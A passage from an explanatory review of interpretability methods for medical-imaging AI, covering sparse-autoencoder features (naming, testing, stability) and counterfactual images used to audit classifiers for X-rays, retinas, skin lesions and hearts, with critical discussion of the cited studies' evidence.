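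Older autoencoders enforce sparsity with a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the scores, where the developer chooses λ. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus this penalty. In the example, the penalty is 5λ for C and 7λ for A and B together, so training selects C. The penalty also makes the scores too low. With λ = 1, a score of 4.5 for C gives a total of 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75, which is lower than the total of 5 for the exact answer. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) reduces this shrinkage by computing separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Many newer designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest scores. In a common variant, that number is an average over many images, so a complicated image can have more active features than a simple one.

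### Nested dictionaries

A larger dictionary can hold more features, but it also lets the sparsity rule distort them more. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes three distortions. In splitting, a general feature such as "punctuation" breaks up into features for commas, full stops and question marks, and no feature for punctuation remains. In composition, features for "red" and "triangle" merge into one for "red triangle". In absorption, a general feature remains but develops exceptions. For example, a 300-feature dictionary for a language model trained on children's stories had a feature for female words, including the name "Lily". In a 1,000-feature dictionary, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily" because a separate feature did.

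Absorption would be a serious problem in a chest X-ray model. Suppose (1, 0) is the direction for a pleural effusion and (0, 1) is the direction for disease on the left side, so a left-sided effusion has the embedding (1, 1). Two features, one along each direction, rebuild it with scores of 1 and a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature along (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds it just as well with a score of 1.41, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. The effusion feature is then inactive for every left-sided effusion, and a radiologist who trusted its name would think the model had missed them. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves more generally that absorption can lower the penalty while leaving the reconstruction perfect, so training favours it.

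Bussmann and colleagues' remedy is a nested dictionary, which they call Matryoshka after the Russian dolls. If the dictionary sizes are 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192, for example, the autoencoder rebuilds each embedding four times, using the first 128 features alone, then the first 512, and so on. Training minimises the four errors together. The first 128 features still have to represent left-sided effusions, even if a later feature specialises in them, because the smallest dictionary would otherwise rebuild the embeddings of those X-rays badly. In an artificial test with known features, an ordinary autoencoder's general features switched off whenever a specific one was active, while the nested version's stayed on, though its reconstruction error was slightly larger.

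### From a direction to a name

The trained dictionary is a list of thousands of numbered directions, one for each feature. To name a feature, researchers run many images through the model and the autoencoder and pick out those that activate it most. They give these images, or the reports written about them, to a language model or a vision-language model (which accepts images and text) and ask what the images have in common.

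They then test the description, usually with another AI model as the judge. In a matching test, the judge sees the images and must pick their description from a list that also includes descriptions of other features. In a detection test, the judge receives the description and a mixture of new examples, and must identify the ones that activate the feature. Detection is the stricter test because the description has to predict how the feature responds to examples that weren't used to write it.

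### CT and MRI scans

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, applied this procedure to 909,873 image slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. The scans came from ten institutions, three of which supplied only test images. They had no written reports, so the features' names had to come from the images and from recorded facts such as the type of scan, the organs visible and the patient's age.

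They compared BiomedParse, a foundation model specialised for biomedical images, with DINOv3, a general-purpose one. As a control, they used an untrained copy of BiomedParse with random weights. For each of the three models, they trained nested autoencoders in 32 settings, varying the dictionary size and the number of active features. The ranges in the table cover all 32 settings.

| Measure | BiomedParse | DINOv3 | Random weights |
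|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the embedding's variation rebuilt | 0.89–0.94 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.59–0.92 |
| AUROC for anatomy, full embedding | 0.907 | 0.912 | not given |
| AUROC for anatomy, sparse features | 0.82 at best | 0.85 at best | 0.61–0.65 |
| Share of full AUROC kept with ten features | 87.8% | 82.4% | not given |
| Organ score of the ten cleanest features | 0.04–0.39 | 0.36–0.71 | 0.04–0.20 |
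| Names ranked first by the judge | 70 of 100 | 83 of 100 | not tested |

The shares of performance kept with ten features are misleadingly high, because guessing alone would keep 55%. With ten features, the AUROC is about 0.80 for BiomedParse and 0.75 for DINOv3. These are still good results for so few numbers, since the full embeddings contain 1,536 and 1,024 respectively.

The organ score measures how monosemantic a feature is. It takes the ten images that activate the feature most and multiplies two quantities: how much the sets of visible organs overlap between images, and how strongly the images concentrate on a few organs. If one image shows the liver and spleen and another shows the liver and a kidney, they share one organ out of three, an overlap of 0.33. DINOv3's features scored much higher than BiomedParse's, and its worst setting almost equalled BiomedParse's best. Wesp and colleagues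 suggest that the richness of what a model has learned matters more than medical training. However, they compared only two trained models, which also differ in design, so the difference in scores could have another cause.

The naming test used the 100 features with the highest organ scores from each model's best autoencoder. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, described each feature from five varied images. A separate run of MedGemma then ranked that description against four decoys, using the same five images. The true description ranked first for 70 of BiomedParse's features and 83 of DINOv3's, compared with 20 expected from guessing.

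This was an easy test. The 100 features were the cleanest among thousands, and the decoys came from other features chosen at random, so the judge might have to choose between a description of a knee MRI and one of an abdominal CT. The judge also saw the same images the description was based on. No clinician checked any of the names, and Wesp and colleagues describe clinician review as a key next step.

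The scans covered normal anatomy and excluded diseased cases, so the named features describe organs, scan types, viewing planes and kinds of patient, and none could be matched to a sign of disease. Wesp and colleagues show that the model encodes these features, but they did not study a diagnostic model's answers or alter any feature to see what changed, so their results don't show whether a diagnostic model uses them. The same group has since extracted features from hospital patients' data, and in *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) test those features as markers of future disease.

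### Chest X-rays

Work on chest X-rays began earlier and could use existing written reports. Abdulaal and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 49,152 features on the embeddings of Rad-DINO, a chest X-ray encoder. A language model described each feature using the radiologists' reports on the X-rays that activated that feature most. There were features for a curved spine, fluid on one side of the chest, and pacemakers. For a new X-ray, a language model combined the descriptions of the active features into a report.

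The resulting reports had an average F1 score of 34.3% across 14 common findings, compared with 22.5% for CheXagent, a model trained on 1.1 million scans, and 41.6% for the specialised model MAIRA-2. One radiologist reviewed 165 sentences from 30 reports and made 7% fewer edits to the new system's sentences than to those of its competitors.

This reporting system is designed to use its named features, much as a concept bottleneck model uses its concepts. The experiment shows only that the features are available to a separate diagnostic model built on the same encoder. Abdulaal and colleagues also altered the features for pacemakers and enlarged hearts and used an image generator to draw the results. The images changed as expected from the names, which supports the names, but this test didn't involve diagnosis either.

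Doubling the size of the dictionary made the reports less accurate, and so did halving it. Abdulaal and colleagues suspect that features can become more specific than the reports used to describe them. A name taken from reports can also be wrong when a feature responds to something radiologists don't write down, because the language model will then name the feature after whatever else those patients have in common.

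In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) studied MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and reports. They had MedGemma name features from the X-rays themselves, then tested whether it could use those descriptions to pick out the X-rays that activated each feature. For 21 distinct descriptions, its accuracy was above 70%, where guessing gives 50%. Only two of the original numbers in the embedding reached that level. The dictionary had 16 times as many sparse features as the embedding had numbers, so comparing the counts is unfair, but a larger share of the sparse features also scored well. Accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled the names among the features.

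Even the best names can mix several findings. The top one, at 82%, was "Severe pulmonary edema with significant air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema", which combines fluid in the lungs, trapped air and air under the skin. Another combined a cardiac device with pulmonary oedema. These features may each represent several signs, or MedGemma may have listed everything it detected in a group of very sick patients. Renzulli and colleagues had no medical expert check the names and did not test whether the features affect a diagnosis, so their results too show only encoding.

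Most studies score only a selection of their features, so it is hard to know how many can be named. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, scored nearly all of the 16,384 features they extracted from MAIRA-2. A language model named each feature from 50 examples, and a judge tested the name on up to 200 others. Only 288 features, or 1.8%, had an F1 score above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5. Scores just above 0.5 are also weak evidence that a name is accurate. If half the examples activate a feature, a judge who answers "yes" every time gets an F1 of 0.67, so a name vague enough to fit every X-ray could get the same score. Bouzid and colleagues found that the names tended to be too general.

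One successful name, "Aortic tortuosity or calcification identified in chest imaging", scored 0.89. Another, for a feature related to the word "however" in a report, scored 0.93. The second feature is useful for understanding a model that writes, but it is not a clinical sign.

Bouzid and colleagues also tested whether increasing a feature changes the report in the way its name predicts. They added the feature's direction, multiplied by ten, to MAIRA-2's internal numbers while it was writing. A language model then judged whether the report had changed as predicted and whether anything else had changed. They tested a set of well-named features on 7,906 X-ray studies. Even for the most successful feature, only 11.3% of reports showed the intended change and no other. About 35% of reports didn't change at all. Increasing a feature named for notifying a doctor by telephone added a collapsed lung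 and fluid on the left side to one report. These features can clearly influence the report, but a name that describes when a feature is active may not describe its effect on the report.

### Mammograms

Nakka (2025), in *Mammo-SAE*, studied Mammo-CLIP, the mammography model whose units Salahuddin and colleagues labelled with phrases. Nakka tested features more directly, by removing them from the model and measuring how well it still detected a finding. Nakka trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on small patches of the images and ranked the features by their average activity in mammograms with and without a given finding (a mass or suspicious calcification). Keeping about ten top features and setting the rest to zero nearly restored the original AUROC in several cases. Setting more than ten top features to zero and keeping the rest made the AUROC fall sharply.

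The model therefore uses these features as a group, but it is less clear that it uses them because of what they represent. The most active features carry much of the embedding, so removing them could harm the model's performance whatever they represent. Nakka does not compare them with equally active features chosen at random. One highly active feature responded to the image background and was about as active in images with calcification as in those without it. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model relies partly on irrelevant features. But a feature that has the same value in both groups can't help to separate them, and the experiment did not test the effect of removing this feature alone.

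The match between the features and the marked findings is also uncertain. Judging from heat maps, Nakka found that seven of the top ten calcification features were active in the area annotators had marked, and that the features for masses matched poorly. But when overlap was measured on a scale from 0 to 1, four of the mass features scored higher than any calcification feature. Those four scored between 0.29 and 0.32, while the best calcification feature scored 0.28 and three others scored below 0.01.

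### Hospital records

The method also works on non-visual data. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, applied it to FlatASCEND. This model reads a hospital record as a sequence of coded events, such as a drug or a laboratory result, and predicts what comes next. At the input, 45.7% of the features responded to a single code. Six layers later, features responded to about 30 codes on average.

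Some of these later features resemble patterns that a clinician would recognise. One responded to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which are used together to sedate ventilated patients. Another responded mainly to high troponin, a sign of damage to the heart muscle, along with a raised white cell count. This feature was the best single predictor of death.

Turning the embedding into sparse features lost information. Sainsbury and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of each record. In one collection, the features had an AUROC of 0.871 and the full embeddings 0.880. In another, the features had an AUROC of 0.836, below both the full embeddings (0.914) and a simple count of the codes (0.864). With complete records, the features reached 0.997 or higher, but a complete record can contain entries that strongly indicate the patient is about to die, such as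 an order for comfort care.

To test whether FlatASCEND uses these features, the researchers chose warfarin, a drug that slows clotting and so raises a blood test called INR. FlatASCEND can generate a patient's future record with and without the drug. If the model relies on the features for a high INR, removing them should weaken warfarin's effect in the generated records. Replacing an embedding with its imperfect reconstruction disturbs the model even when every feature keeps its value, so the researchers subtracted only the chosen features' contribution from the original embedding. This reduced the disturbance about 86-fold.

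The results were inconclusive. In three of four experiments, the chosen features had a larger effect than random sets of the same size did on average, but in all four the effect was within the random sets' range. FlatASCEND encodes the features, but the experiments did not establish that it uses them to link warfarin to INR.

### Removing named features from a cancer grader

A study of prostate cancer gives the clearest evidence of use so far. Pathologists grade this cancer by the arrangement of its glands and assign each region a Gleason pattern from 3 to 5, where 5 is the most aggressive. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, trained a nested autoencoder on the embeddings of 4,048 biopsies. The autoencoder describes each patch of tissue, about 32 micrometres across, with 2,048 features.

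The names came from pathologists. On samples of prostate tissue, panels of three had outlined structures such as cribriform glands, which are full of holes like a sieve. Zafeiriou and colleagues trained the autoencoder further on 812 of these samples so that a few of its features would predict the outlines. This gave names to 69 features, covering six structures. On biopsies from another hospital, the features for cribriform glands detected them with an AUROC of 0.849.

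A separate network assigns the grade from all 2,048 features, so it might not have used the 69 named ones. When the researchers set the named features for one pattern to zero, between 49% and 98% of the network's predictions of that pattern disappeared. They repeated the test with 20 random sets of unnamed features, each as large and as active as the named set. The named set always had the largest effect. If it were no more important than the others, it would have the largest effect of the 21 sets only about 5% of the time.

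These percentages don't measure the named features' coverage, because if the network needs both named and unnamed features to recognise a pattern, removing either could eliminate most predictions of that pattern. Where only 49% disappeared, the network could still recognise the pattern about half the time from unnamed features alone. The extra training also pulled the 69 features towards the pathologists' outlines, so they are not purely the model's own. Nor do they separate all six structures. Two of the structures in pattern 5 share most of their features with a third, because the structures tend to occur together in the outlines.

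### Good reconstruction without meaning

A small reconstruction error is weak evidence that an autoencoder has worked, though it is often the first evidence. In Wesp and colleagues' control experiment, an autoencoder in the best setting rebuilt 92% of the variation in embeddings from an untrained network with random weights.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on data whose true features were known. They packed 3,200 artificial features into embeddings of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time and some much more common than others. All four designs they tried reconstructed about 71% of the variation, but three of them, including the nested design, recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. The fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, which is worrying for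 medicine, where many important signs are rare.

They also trained autoencoders on a real language model while forcing the directions to stay close to their random starting values. These constrained autoencoders scored nearly as well as normal ones in tests of their features' names (an average of 0.87 compared with 0.90) and about the same when used to make targeted changes to the model (0.73 compared with 0.72). A good average score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has learned the model's real features.

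Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. In many settings, especially with larger models, the features of a random model received naming scores similar to those of a trained one. The random model's features were simpler, and many responded to only one or a few words. An autoencoder can find such features because the words are already distinct in the input. The same could happen with images, since a random network still responds differently to a bright CT slice and a dark one.

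Heap and colleagues recommend a random-weight control as a routine check. Wesp and colleagues used one, and it did much worse than the trained models on anatomy and organ scores. But they left it out of the naming test because they said its features lacked meaning, so we don't know how many of the names for its features the judge would have ranked first.

### Features that change between runs

Training an autoencoder starts from random values, and different starting values can produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000 recurred between runs for one language model. For FlatASCEND, 21% recurred over three runs, and Sainsbury and colleagues warn against treating its individual features as stable. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka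 Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nesting does not guarantee consistency either. If a hospital retrained its autoencoder, most of the features its doctors had learned to recognise could disappear, even though the diagnostic model was the same.

To find out why this happens, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same small language model (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but most features recurred either in nearly all of them or in almost none. The stable features carried most of the information the language model needed to predict the next word. The unstable ones were active less often and tended to respond to superficial things such as word fragments.

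Taken together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the embedding in every run, so they were not pure noise, but each run divided the region differently. Similarly, one person can describe a place on a map by its distance north and east, and another by its distance north-east and north-west. Both descriptions fully specify the place, even though they use different directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues' remedy is to pool the features from several runs, remove near-duplicates and build a new dictionary from those that recur most often. After brief further training, this dictionary rebuilt the embeddings about as well as an ordinary one. In a medical model, the discarded features would be worth checking, because they might include a rare sign. Another option is to use groups of features. Zafeiriou and colleagues add up all the features for a structure to map where it occurs,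 and five of their six maps stayed accurate when they repeated the training, including with new autoencoders.

### Names that fit the examples but not the feature

A feature's most active examples may not represent the rest. Suppose a feature is active in 2,000 chest X-rays and all of the top 20 show a pleural effusion. A language model will call it "pleural effusion". If only 600 of the other 1,980 show one, the name is right for 31% of the 2,000. The feature might respond to X-rays taken in bed, which are more common among very sick patients. A matching test on the top images would not reveal this.

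This problem has been observed in language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that feature names scored much lower on random passages than on a mix that included the passages that activated the feature most, but still higher than names for other kinds of unit. Bouzid and colleagues tested their names on new examples, but took the positive examples from the fifth with the highest activation. Their scores therefore don't show whether a name fits when the feature is weakly active.

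A better test would draw examples from the feature's whole range of activity and include near misses as negatives. For "pleural effusion", the near misses could be X-rays of a partly collapsed lung, or X-rays taken in bed that show no fluid. Someone other than the model that named the feature should judge the result. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) cites work in which pathologists interpreted the sparse features of the foundation model Virchow2 and used them to audit and steer it.

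## How can a clinician be shown what a feature looks like?

A feature's name is someone's interpretation, and a clinician given only the name cannot check it. Researchers can show the property itself with a counterfactual image, a realistic version of an image altered so that the model's answer changes. For example, an image generator can redraw a photograph of a patient's retina with slightly wider veins. If the model then gives a higher probability that the patient smokes, an ophthalmologist can compare the two pictures and describe the difference, whereas a heat map would only show where it is. The comparison also helps to show whether the model uses the property, because the researcher changes the input and measures the effect on the answer.

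### Training a generator around a classifier

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, set out a procedure with four steps:

1. Train a classifier on one task, then freeze it.
2. Train an image generator on the same images, with the frozen classifier as a guide.
3. Change the generator's internal numbers one at a time and keep those that move the classifier's score most. Each of these is a candidate attribute.
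4. Show a panel of experts the same patient's image with each attribute strengthened and weakened, and ask what has changed and why it might matter.

The classifier has to guide the generator because a generator can learn to draw convincing retinas and still leave out a faint detail on which the classifier depends. The generator condenses each image into a list of numbers and redraws the image from that list. Training makes this total small:

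realism error + 0.1 × redrawing error + 0.1 × classifier error

The realism error is large when a second network can tell redrawn images from real ones. The redrawing error measures how far the new image departs from the original. The classifier error compares the classifier's probability for the original, p, with its probability for the redrawn image, q:

classifier error = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

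The error is zero when the classifier gives the original photograph and the redrawn version the same probability. If it gives 0.9 to a smoker's photograph and 0.6 to the redrawn version, the error is 0.23, and the redrawing has lost or altered something the classifier uses.

The supplement to an earlier version of the paper (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team chose the attributes. The generator has 5,952 internal numbers that control an image's appearance. The team discarded 2,048 because they tended to make coarse, unrealistic changes. They raised and lowered each of the others by four standard deviations in 1,000 images, half from each category, and counted how often the classifier's probability moved by more than 0.15. An attribute passed if this happened in roughly 10% of the images in both categories, or 20% in one, and if its effect had a consistent direction.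 The team adjusted these cut-offs by hand for each task.

For eight tasks, 42 attributes passed. The panel didn't have time for all of them, so one expert in each field picked 15, preferring changes that were easy to see, did not repeat one another and looked physiologically plausible.

### What the panel recognised

The chest X-ray panel included a radiologist, and the panel for the two kinds of eye photograph included two ophthalmologists. Both panels also had machine-learning engineers, epidemiologists and a specialist in how people use computers. The table lists the 15 attributes the panels discussed. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the preceding months.

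| Prediction | Image | AUROC | Changes that raised the score | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Front of the eye | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens; dimmer red reflection from the retina | Both known signs |
| Low haemoglobin | Front of the eye | 0.79 | Fainter vessels on the white of the eye; thicker eyeliner | Known sign; probable confounder |
| HbA1c of 9% or more | Front of the eye | 0.70 | Paler eyelid margin; thinner ring around the cornea | Possibly new; probable selection effect |
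| Smoking | Retina | 0.71 | Wider veins | Known association |
| High blood pressure | Retina | 0.78 | Narrower arteries | Known sign |
| Male sex | Retina | 0.94 | More visible vessels beneath the retina | Contradicts earlier research |
| Any abnormality | Chest X-ray | 0.97 | Larger left ventricle; wider centre of the chest or more prominent aorta; darker image | Two known signs; probable confounder |
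| Black race | Chest X-ray | 0.96 | More conspicuous bones; smaller upper lungs; lower collarbones | Cause unresolved; two probable confounders |

Seven of the 15 attributes matched something clinicians already knew. Some were useful controls, because doctors look for such spokes when diagnosing cataracts and the method found them without anyone naming them. But the proportion is a poor guide to the 27 attributes the panel did not discuss, because the experts who selected the 15 had favoured plausible changes. The team also meant to study only classifiers with an AUROC of about 0.8 or higher, but those for HbA1c and smoking reached only about 0.7. An attribute that changes the score of a weak classifier may have little to do with the patient's condition.

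The eyeliner example shows why a panel needs more than one kind of expert. The engineers described the change as eye makeup. An ophthalmologist pointed out that women wear more of it and tend to have lower haemoglobin, so the classifier was probably using makeup to infer sex. The team had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. The social scientists asked whether the effect would persist with darker skin or eyeliner of another colour.

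The ring around the cornea was harder to explain, because a thicker ring lowered the score. The clinicians had at first assumed it would raise the score, since both the ring and a high HbA1c become more common with age. Researchers who knew the dataset suggested that this happened because the photographs came from an eye-screening programme for people with diabetes, which referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were relatively healthy. Graphs of HbA1c and eye disease against age supported this explanation.

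The panel's general knowledge also pointed the wrong way on collarbones. They appear higher in X-rays that staff take at a patient's bedside. Black patients in the United States have higher hospitalisation rates, so the panel expected more bedside X-rays among them. In this dataset, however, 76% of White patients' X-rays and 69% of Black patients' X-rays were of the bedside type, which fits the classifier's association of higher collarbones with patients who were not Black. Bedside images may also explain why darker X-rays looked "abnormal" to the classifier, since their exposure varies more and their subjects are usually sicker. (The paper's abstract calls this underexposure, but its results describe overexposed, darker images.)

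The pale eyelid margin is the best candidate for a new sign. The panel suggested disease of the oil glands in the eyelid, which is more common in people with diabetes, but also listed makeup, medication and irritants as possible causes. The abstract also describes the retinal differences between the sexes as previously unknown. That claim is less convincing, because the panel suspected that short sight or pigmentation might differ between the men and women in the dataset. For race, the panel would not conclude that denser bones reflected biology. Bone also can't be the whole explanation, because capping the brightest pixels barely affected Gichoya and colleagues' classifier.

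In their Google Research summary of the paper, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) stress that the method generates hypotheses and does not establish causes. An image pair can show that a classifier responds to eyeliner, but explaining why eyeliner is associated with low haemoglobin requires data about patients.

### The audit of skin-cancer classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues relied less on group discussion and more on blinded reading of many images. They published their audit as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), and DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), gives a fuller account. The five classifiers they audited came from universities, app developers and a competition.

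| Classifier | Origin | Some differences dermatologists saw in its image pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic classifier | Atypical pigment network; pinker image |
| ModelDerm | Academic; a later version has European approval | Strawberry pattern; net-like markings on surrounding skin |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Atypical pigment network; net-like markings on surrounding skin |
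| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Smartphone app | Atypical pigment network; prominent pores |
| SIIM-ISIC | Simplified copy of a 2020 competition winner | Blue-white veil; darker surrounding skin |

The team trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two collections, dermoscopic images and ordinary photographs. The generator made two versions of each original image, one that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. The dermatologists compared the two versions with each other, not with the original, so a flaw the generator added to every image would appear in both and not count as a difference.

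Two dermatologists first rejected images with visible flaws. That left 192 originals, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers. The team shuffled the pairs and hid which classifier had produced each one and which version it had classified as malignant. Each dermatologist worked alone, choosing the image more likely to show a melanoma and recording every difference. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The team grouped those descriptions into a list of terms for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could add new terms as they went. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would take one reader about 24 hours.

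The dermatologists recorded many familiar signs. In addition to darker pigment and atypical networks, all five classifiers generally treated more colours in a mole as evidence of melanoma, as dermatologists do. The dermatologists usually agreed with the classifier about which image looked more malignant, but for ModelDerm's dermoscopic pairs they agreed less often than expected by chance. They agreed most with Scanoma, although other classifiers were more accurate, so agreement with dermatologists is a poor guide to a classifier's accuracy.

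Other cues lay outside the mole. Hair on the surrounding skin generally led the classifiers to rate dermoscopic images as more benign, but it sometimes had the opposite effect in ordinary photographs. Net-like skin markings lowered the scores of Scanoma and ModelDerm. Brown spots nearby raised the score in some classifiers and lowered it in others. These cues may be informative. Brown spots can indicate sun damage, which is more common around melanomas than around harmless moles, and hair may indicate which part of the body is shown. But when classifiers for much the same task use a cue in opposite directions, at least one has probably learned a coincidence in its training images. Colour balance is the clearest shortcut, since it depends on the camera and the lighting.

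Image pairs can also help explain individual errors. Scanoma classified one harmless mole as malignant partly because of its dark pigment and atypical network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied it. A second false alarm was less reasonable, because it depended partly on a lack of net-like markings on the skin around the mole. When ModelDerm missed a melanoma, the generator obtained a malignant score by lightening the pigment, reddening the skin and removing hair. Lighter pigment would not normally make a dermatologist more suspicious.

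The number of pairs in which dermatologists recorded a cue doesn't measure its importance, because they can miss a faint change that has a large effect on the score and notice an obvious one that has a small effect. The two readers usually agreed on the direction of a cue but not on how often it occurred.

### Redrawing the heart from familiar measurements

Some earlier work started from measurements that cardiologists already use. *Learning Interpretable Anatomical Features Through Deep Generative Models* (2018) introduced a classifier for heart disease built on a variational autoencoder, a network that condenses an image into a short list of numbers and can redraw the image from them. The classifier uses the same list, so researchers can change a patient's numbers to raise the disease score and look at the redrawn heart.

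Clough, Oksuz and colleagues (2019), in *Global and Local Interpretability for Cardiac MRI Classification*, combined this approach with concept activation vectors. Their classifier used 50 frames of a single heartbeat to identify coronary artery disease, with an AUROC of 0.78. They found the vector for each heart measurement by comparing the 1,000 people with the highest values and the 1,000 with the lowest in a separate group of 5,000. Moving along the vector for a low peak filling rate (how fast the main pumping chamber refills) raised the disease score in 99.6% of test cases. The figure was 88.8% for a low peak ejection rate and 78.2% for a low ejection fraction, the share of blood the chamber pumps out with each beat.

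Clough and colleagues then added the vector for a low peak ejection rate to one patient's numbers and redrew the heartbeat, which visibly changed how the chamber contracted. A cardiologist can therefore check whether the vector matches its name. However, the measurements came from the same heart outlines that were the classifier's only input, so it is not surprising that the classifier encoded them. The measurements are also related to one another, and the percentages can't separate their effects. When the team used the original scans instead, the AUROC was 0.81, but the redrawn images were too blurred to interpret.

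Puyol-Antón, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Deep Models for Cardiac Resynchronisation Therapy Response Prediction*, used a similar network to predict which patients would benefit from a treatment that coordinates the heart's contractions. Their system redraws the heart as the prediction changes from one answer to the other.

### Diffusion models

Many recent generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to a real image in many small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse each step. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new image.

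Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, adapted this process to redraw a particular patient's retina. They add noise for half of the usual 1,000 steps, so that some of the original structure survives, and then remove it again. At each step on the way back, they shift the result:

shift = a × (direction that raises the target diagnosis) + b × (direction back towards the original)

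The classifier supplies the first direction, and the weights a and b balance the two. The diffusion model keeps the image looking like a real retina. This lets the system add signs of diabetic retinopathy to an image of a healthy eye, or remove them from an image of a diseased one, in a little over a minute per image.

Editing an image to change an ordinary classifier's score may not produce a visible difference, because changes too small for a person to notice can be enough to move the score. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore trained a second, "robust" classifier to resist such changes. Edits based on the robust classifier produce visible lesions, but it is less accurate, so they follow its direction of change only as far as it stays close to the ordinary classifier's. The resulting pictures are clearer but are weaker evidence about the ordinary classifier, since some of what they show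 may come from the robust one.

*Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) avoids this mismatch by using one diffusion model both to classify the image and to generate the counterfactual. The model reconstructs the image under each possible diagnosis and selects the diagnosis with the smallest reconstruction error. The reconstruction under the other diagnosis is the counterfactual. In one example, the counterfactual changed a melanoma's colour and intensity to show a healthy version of the same lesion.

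*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) extends diffusion counterfactuals to models that analyse tissue slides. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) edits an image in a quarter of a second without using a classifier. Its pictures show how two groups of images differ, but a particular classifier may not use those differences. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) instead uses only the classifier to compute the change. The paper leaves open whether clinicians find the results useful for checking models.

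### Several changes at once

If the mole in a counterfactual image is both darker and hairier, a dermatologist can't tell which change moved the classifier's score. The method that DeGrave and colleagues started from had this problem because it could alter a property the classifier didn't use if that property tended to occur with one it did use. They traced the problem to the part of the generator that assesses realism and redesigned it so that training allows only changes that help to move the score. Lang and colleagues change one internal number at a time, which helps, although one number can still control several visible properties.

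*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adds a finding to a real chest X-ray in response to a written request. When the researchers added single findings to normal X-rays, all four existing models they tested also raised their scores for other findings. They interpret this as evidence of shortcuts. But radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images edited to show fluid in the lungs, and in 35 to 50% of those edited to show most other findings, so a model that reports an enlarged heart in such an image is correct. The evidence for shortcuts is stronger where the added finding and the one with the raised score are medically unrelated, as with lung fluid and a hernia, because the system rarely added unrelated findings.

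One way to check is to have blinded readers list every change they see, then repeat the analysis on images with only the intended change. Another is to make the change without a generator, as in DeGrave and colleagues' colour test, which lowered DeepDerm's score by up to 0.17 on average. Direct editing also guards against changes too subtle for people to see, which Cooke and colleagues acknowledge may be present in their images. But it works for few properties, because nobody can reliably add an atypical pigment network without changing anything else. Even brightness proved difficult. DeGrave and colleagues tried to use it to separate skin tone from lighting, but the results depended on how they adjusted the images.

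Cooke and colleagues also trained a new model on both real and edited X-rays. Its AUROC improved for five of six findings on images from other hospitals, and it relied less on unrelated findings. But it tended to underestimate one finding when another was present, probably because they had added only one finding to each edited image.

### Invented anatomy

A generator can also draw structures that do not occur in the body. Ilanchezian and colleagues describe an earlier method that removed lesions from retinal photographs by covering them with unnatural blood vessels. Researchers usually check for such errors by asking specialists to pick out the generated image from among real ones. When Ilanchezian and colleagues ran this test, experts could not pick out the generated retinal photographs, but they identified generated cross-sectional scans of the retina more often than chance.

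The real images are essential to that test. Radiologists judged 93% of Cooke and colleagues' 800 edited X-rays realistic, but they saw no real X-rays for comparison, so nobody knows how many real ones they would have judged unrealistic.

An edited X-ray can look realistic and still show a different patient's anatomy. Cooke and colleagues therefore compared edited X-rays with real follow-up X-rays of people who had later developed the same finding. The edited images were closer to the patient's first X-ray than the real follow-ups were by one automatic measure of similarity, but further from it by two others. Because these measures disagree, a clinician should compare the edited image with the original before trusting it.

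### Properties the generator cannot draw

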